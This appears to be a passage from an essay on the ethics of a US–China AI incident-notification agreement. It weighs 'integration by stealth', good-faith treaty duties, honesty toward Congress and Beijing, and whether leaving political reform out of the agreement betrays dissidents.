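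### Integration by stealth

Functionalists have been accused of deception. In *Dilemmas of European Integration* (2005), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone criticised what he called "integration by stealth". He argued that European leaders knew voters did not want a federation, so they pursued political union through economic measures that looked technical. A measure could then count as a success because it moved powers to Brussels, even if it served its stated purpose poorly.

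Cultivated spillover occurs when officials of a joint body broker deals that enlarge its role. If Majone is right, the term is sometimes a euphemism for stealth. The objection to stealth is partly practical, because people who choose a policy for a hidden purpose have less reason to care whether it serves the stated one. A joint AI testing centre that American officials wanted mainly for the contacts it created might test AI poorly.

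Another objection is that functional agencies escape democratic control, since experts make decisions that voters cannot easily reverse. Mitrany thought that people who understood a task and depended on it could supervise an agency better than a general parliament could. Majone had earlier defended independent regulators, provided that they had narrow mandates and that courts could review their work, but he objects to using them for ends that nobody voted for.

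Defenders of European integration reply that the purpose was never secret. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, announced the coal and steel plan in May 1950 as "a first step in the federation of Europe". National parliaments ratified the treaties and could refuse to, as the French National Assembly showed in 1954 when it rejected a planned European Defence Community. The American political scientist Andrew Moravcsik has argued that governments keep the Union's powers limited and under close control.

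These answers are good for the founding treaties but weaker for some later episodes. In 2005, French and Dutch voters rejected a constitution for the European Union in referendums. Two years later, governments put most of its contents into the Lisbon Treaty, which both countries ratified through their parliaments without another referendum. This was legal and public, so "stealth" may be the wrong word, but some voters understandably felt cheated.

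The outline incident agreement provides a safeguard by requiring a separate written text for new subjects. Spillover could still happen, but officials who found that they needed joint testing would have to say so openly and win approval for it.

### What treaty law requires

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires parties to a treaty to perform it in good faith. They must also interpret it in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its terms and in light of its object and purpose. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts much of the convention as customary law.

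These duties concern conduct much more than motives. An American government that hoped for the end of one-party rule would still be performing the agreement in good faith if it sent every notice promptly and accurately. A government that withheld a warning for three days would not be acting in good faith, even if it admired the Chinese system. A government could also break the duty while following the letter of the agreement, for example by wording a notice so vaguely that nobody could act on it.

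The convention's article on fraud comes closer to addressing motives. It lets a state treat its consent as invalid if another negotiating state obtained it by fraudulent conduct. Staying silent about a hope that values will converge would hardly qualify, but falsely assuring Beijing that the yearly review had no intelligence or political purpose might, if Beijing signed because of that assurance. Governments have almost never invoked this article, though, and China would be far more likely to stop cooperating.

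International law also does not forbid a country to hope for another's political reform, or to say so. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice treated coercion as the essence of unlawful intervention. Persuasion and example are therefore lawful, even when Beijing dislikes them.

All of this assumes a binding treaty, but the incident channel so far rests on two announcements that may not be legally binding. If they aren't, good faith is mainly a matter of reputation.

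### Selling the pact at home

A government can also mislead its own citizens. Suppose the White House needs a few more votes in Congress for an incident agreement and says the agreement will open up Chinese society. Officials who believe this are making a forecast that may be wrong, but officials who do not believe it are deceiving Congress by claiming an aim they do not have. Perhaps the most common case is in between, where a politician exaggerates a real but faint hope.

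This is dishonest, and it also gives voters the wrong standard for judging the agreement. Ten years later, the notices may have prevented several disasters, but critics will say the policy failed if China is no freer. The promises made for trade with China had a somewhat similar effect on people who had supported it for political reasons.

In the opposite deception, a president might tell voters that the agreement is purely technical while his staff plan to use it against the Party. Congress would then be unable to weigh the risk that Beijing would find out and stop sending warnings. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a published incident notice could show criminals which computers were vulnerable, but that doesn't justify hiding the agreement's purpose.

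An American government cannot keep its messages to Congress and Beijing separate, because Chinese diplomats read the Congressional Record and members of Congress can read what Beijing publishes. The safest course is to give both the same account. Officials should not use a hope to win votes in Congress if they are unwilling to admit it in Beijing.

### When Beijing is the one hoping

The same standards apply to an authoritarian government that hopes to spread its norms. It is not dishonest for a Chinese official to hope privately that Americans will come to admire strong government when they see how quickly Beijing can order a dangerous system offline. He may also expect the shared vocabulary to drift toward Chinese usage as a side effect. China openly calls for other countries to adopt its technical standards, and their governments can accept or refuse them.

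Chinese negotiators would have a hidden aim if they proposed a broad definition of "incident" to learn which dissidents used American chatbots, while giving a safety reason they did not believe. This would fail Kant's test for the same reason as the American version. It would also fail a condition in *The Law of Peoples*, which allows decent societies to seek wider influence only in ways compatible with other societies' independence and civil liberties.

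The two hopes do not have equally good aims, since one would free people and the other would help a government watch them, and the test does not require a democracy to pretend otherwise. But a government's confidence in its own cause does not entitle it to deceive, since Party officials are confident in theirs too. If each side allowed itself to deceive for causes it considered good, neither could rely on the other's explanation of a clause.

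A hidden aim would be harder to keep secret in Washington than in Beijing. American officials leak, testify to Congress and write memoirs, so the aim would have a fair chance of coming out. Chinese officials face much greater dangers if they talk. American negotiators therefore have more reason to insist on narrow definitions that leave little room for misuse, whatever the motive behind a proposal.

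### Does giving up the hope betray anyone?

Some people think a democracy abandons those living under repression if it stops hoping for change. The Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov made the best-known argument of this kind in August 1973, when he told Western journalists that détente without democratisation would be dangerous. He warned that the West would be helping to build up a heavily armed country that could hide its actions from its neighbours.

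His argument was about safety as well as justice, and it applies to AI. Early in 2003 Chinese officials concealed how many people in Beijing had SARS, a deadly new respiratory disease, until a military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists. The authorities later detained him. A government that silences people like Jiang may not hear about its own accidents in time to report them. Political freedom therefore matters to an incident agreement, even if the agreement can't bring it about.

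But Sakharov did not want arms control to wait until the Soviet Union became free. In a 1980 essay from exile in Gorky, he wrote that war, peace and disarmament must have "absolute priority" even in the most difficult circumstances. A Chinese dissident could take the same view of AI. An escaped system that shut down hospitals in Shanghai would harm the Party's victims along with everyone else.

Leaving political change out of an agreement does not require anyone to stop working for it elsewhere. Governments can, in their own name, condemn the imprisonment of Chinese lawyers, admit refugees and fund uncensored news, and private groups can do more. Governments should refuse any clause that requires silence about repression in return for safety warnings.

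This answer is only as strong as the human rights work done elsewhere, and the United States gave up much of that work in 2025. If a government tells dissidents that human rights belong in another channel and then closes that channel, they have good reason to feel betrayed by the closure, though not by the incident agreement.
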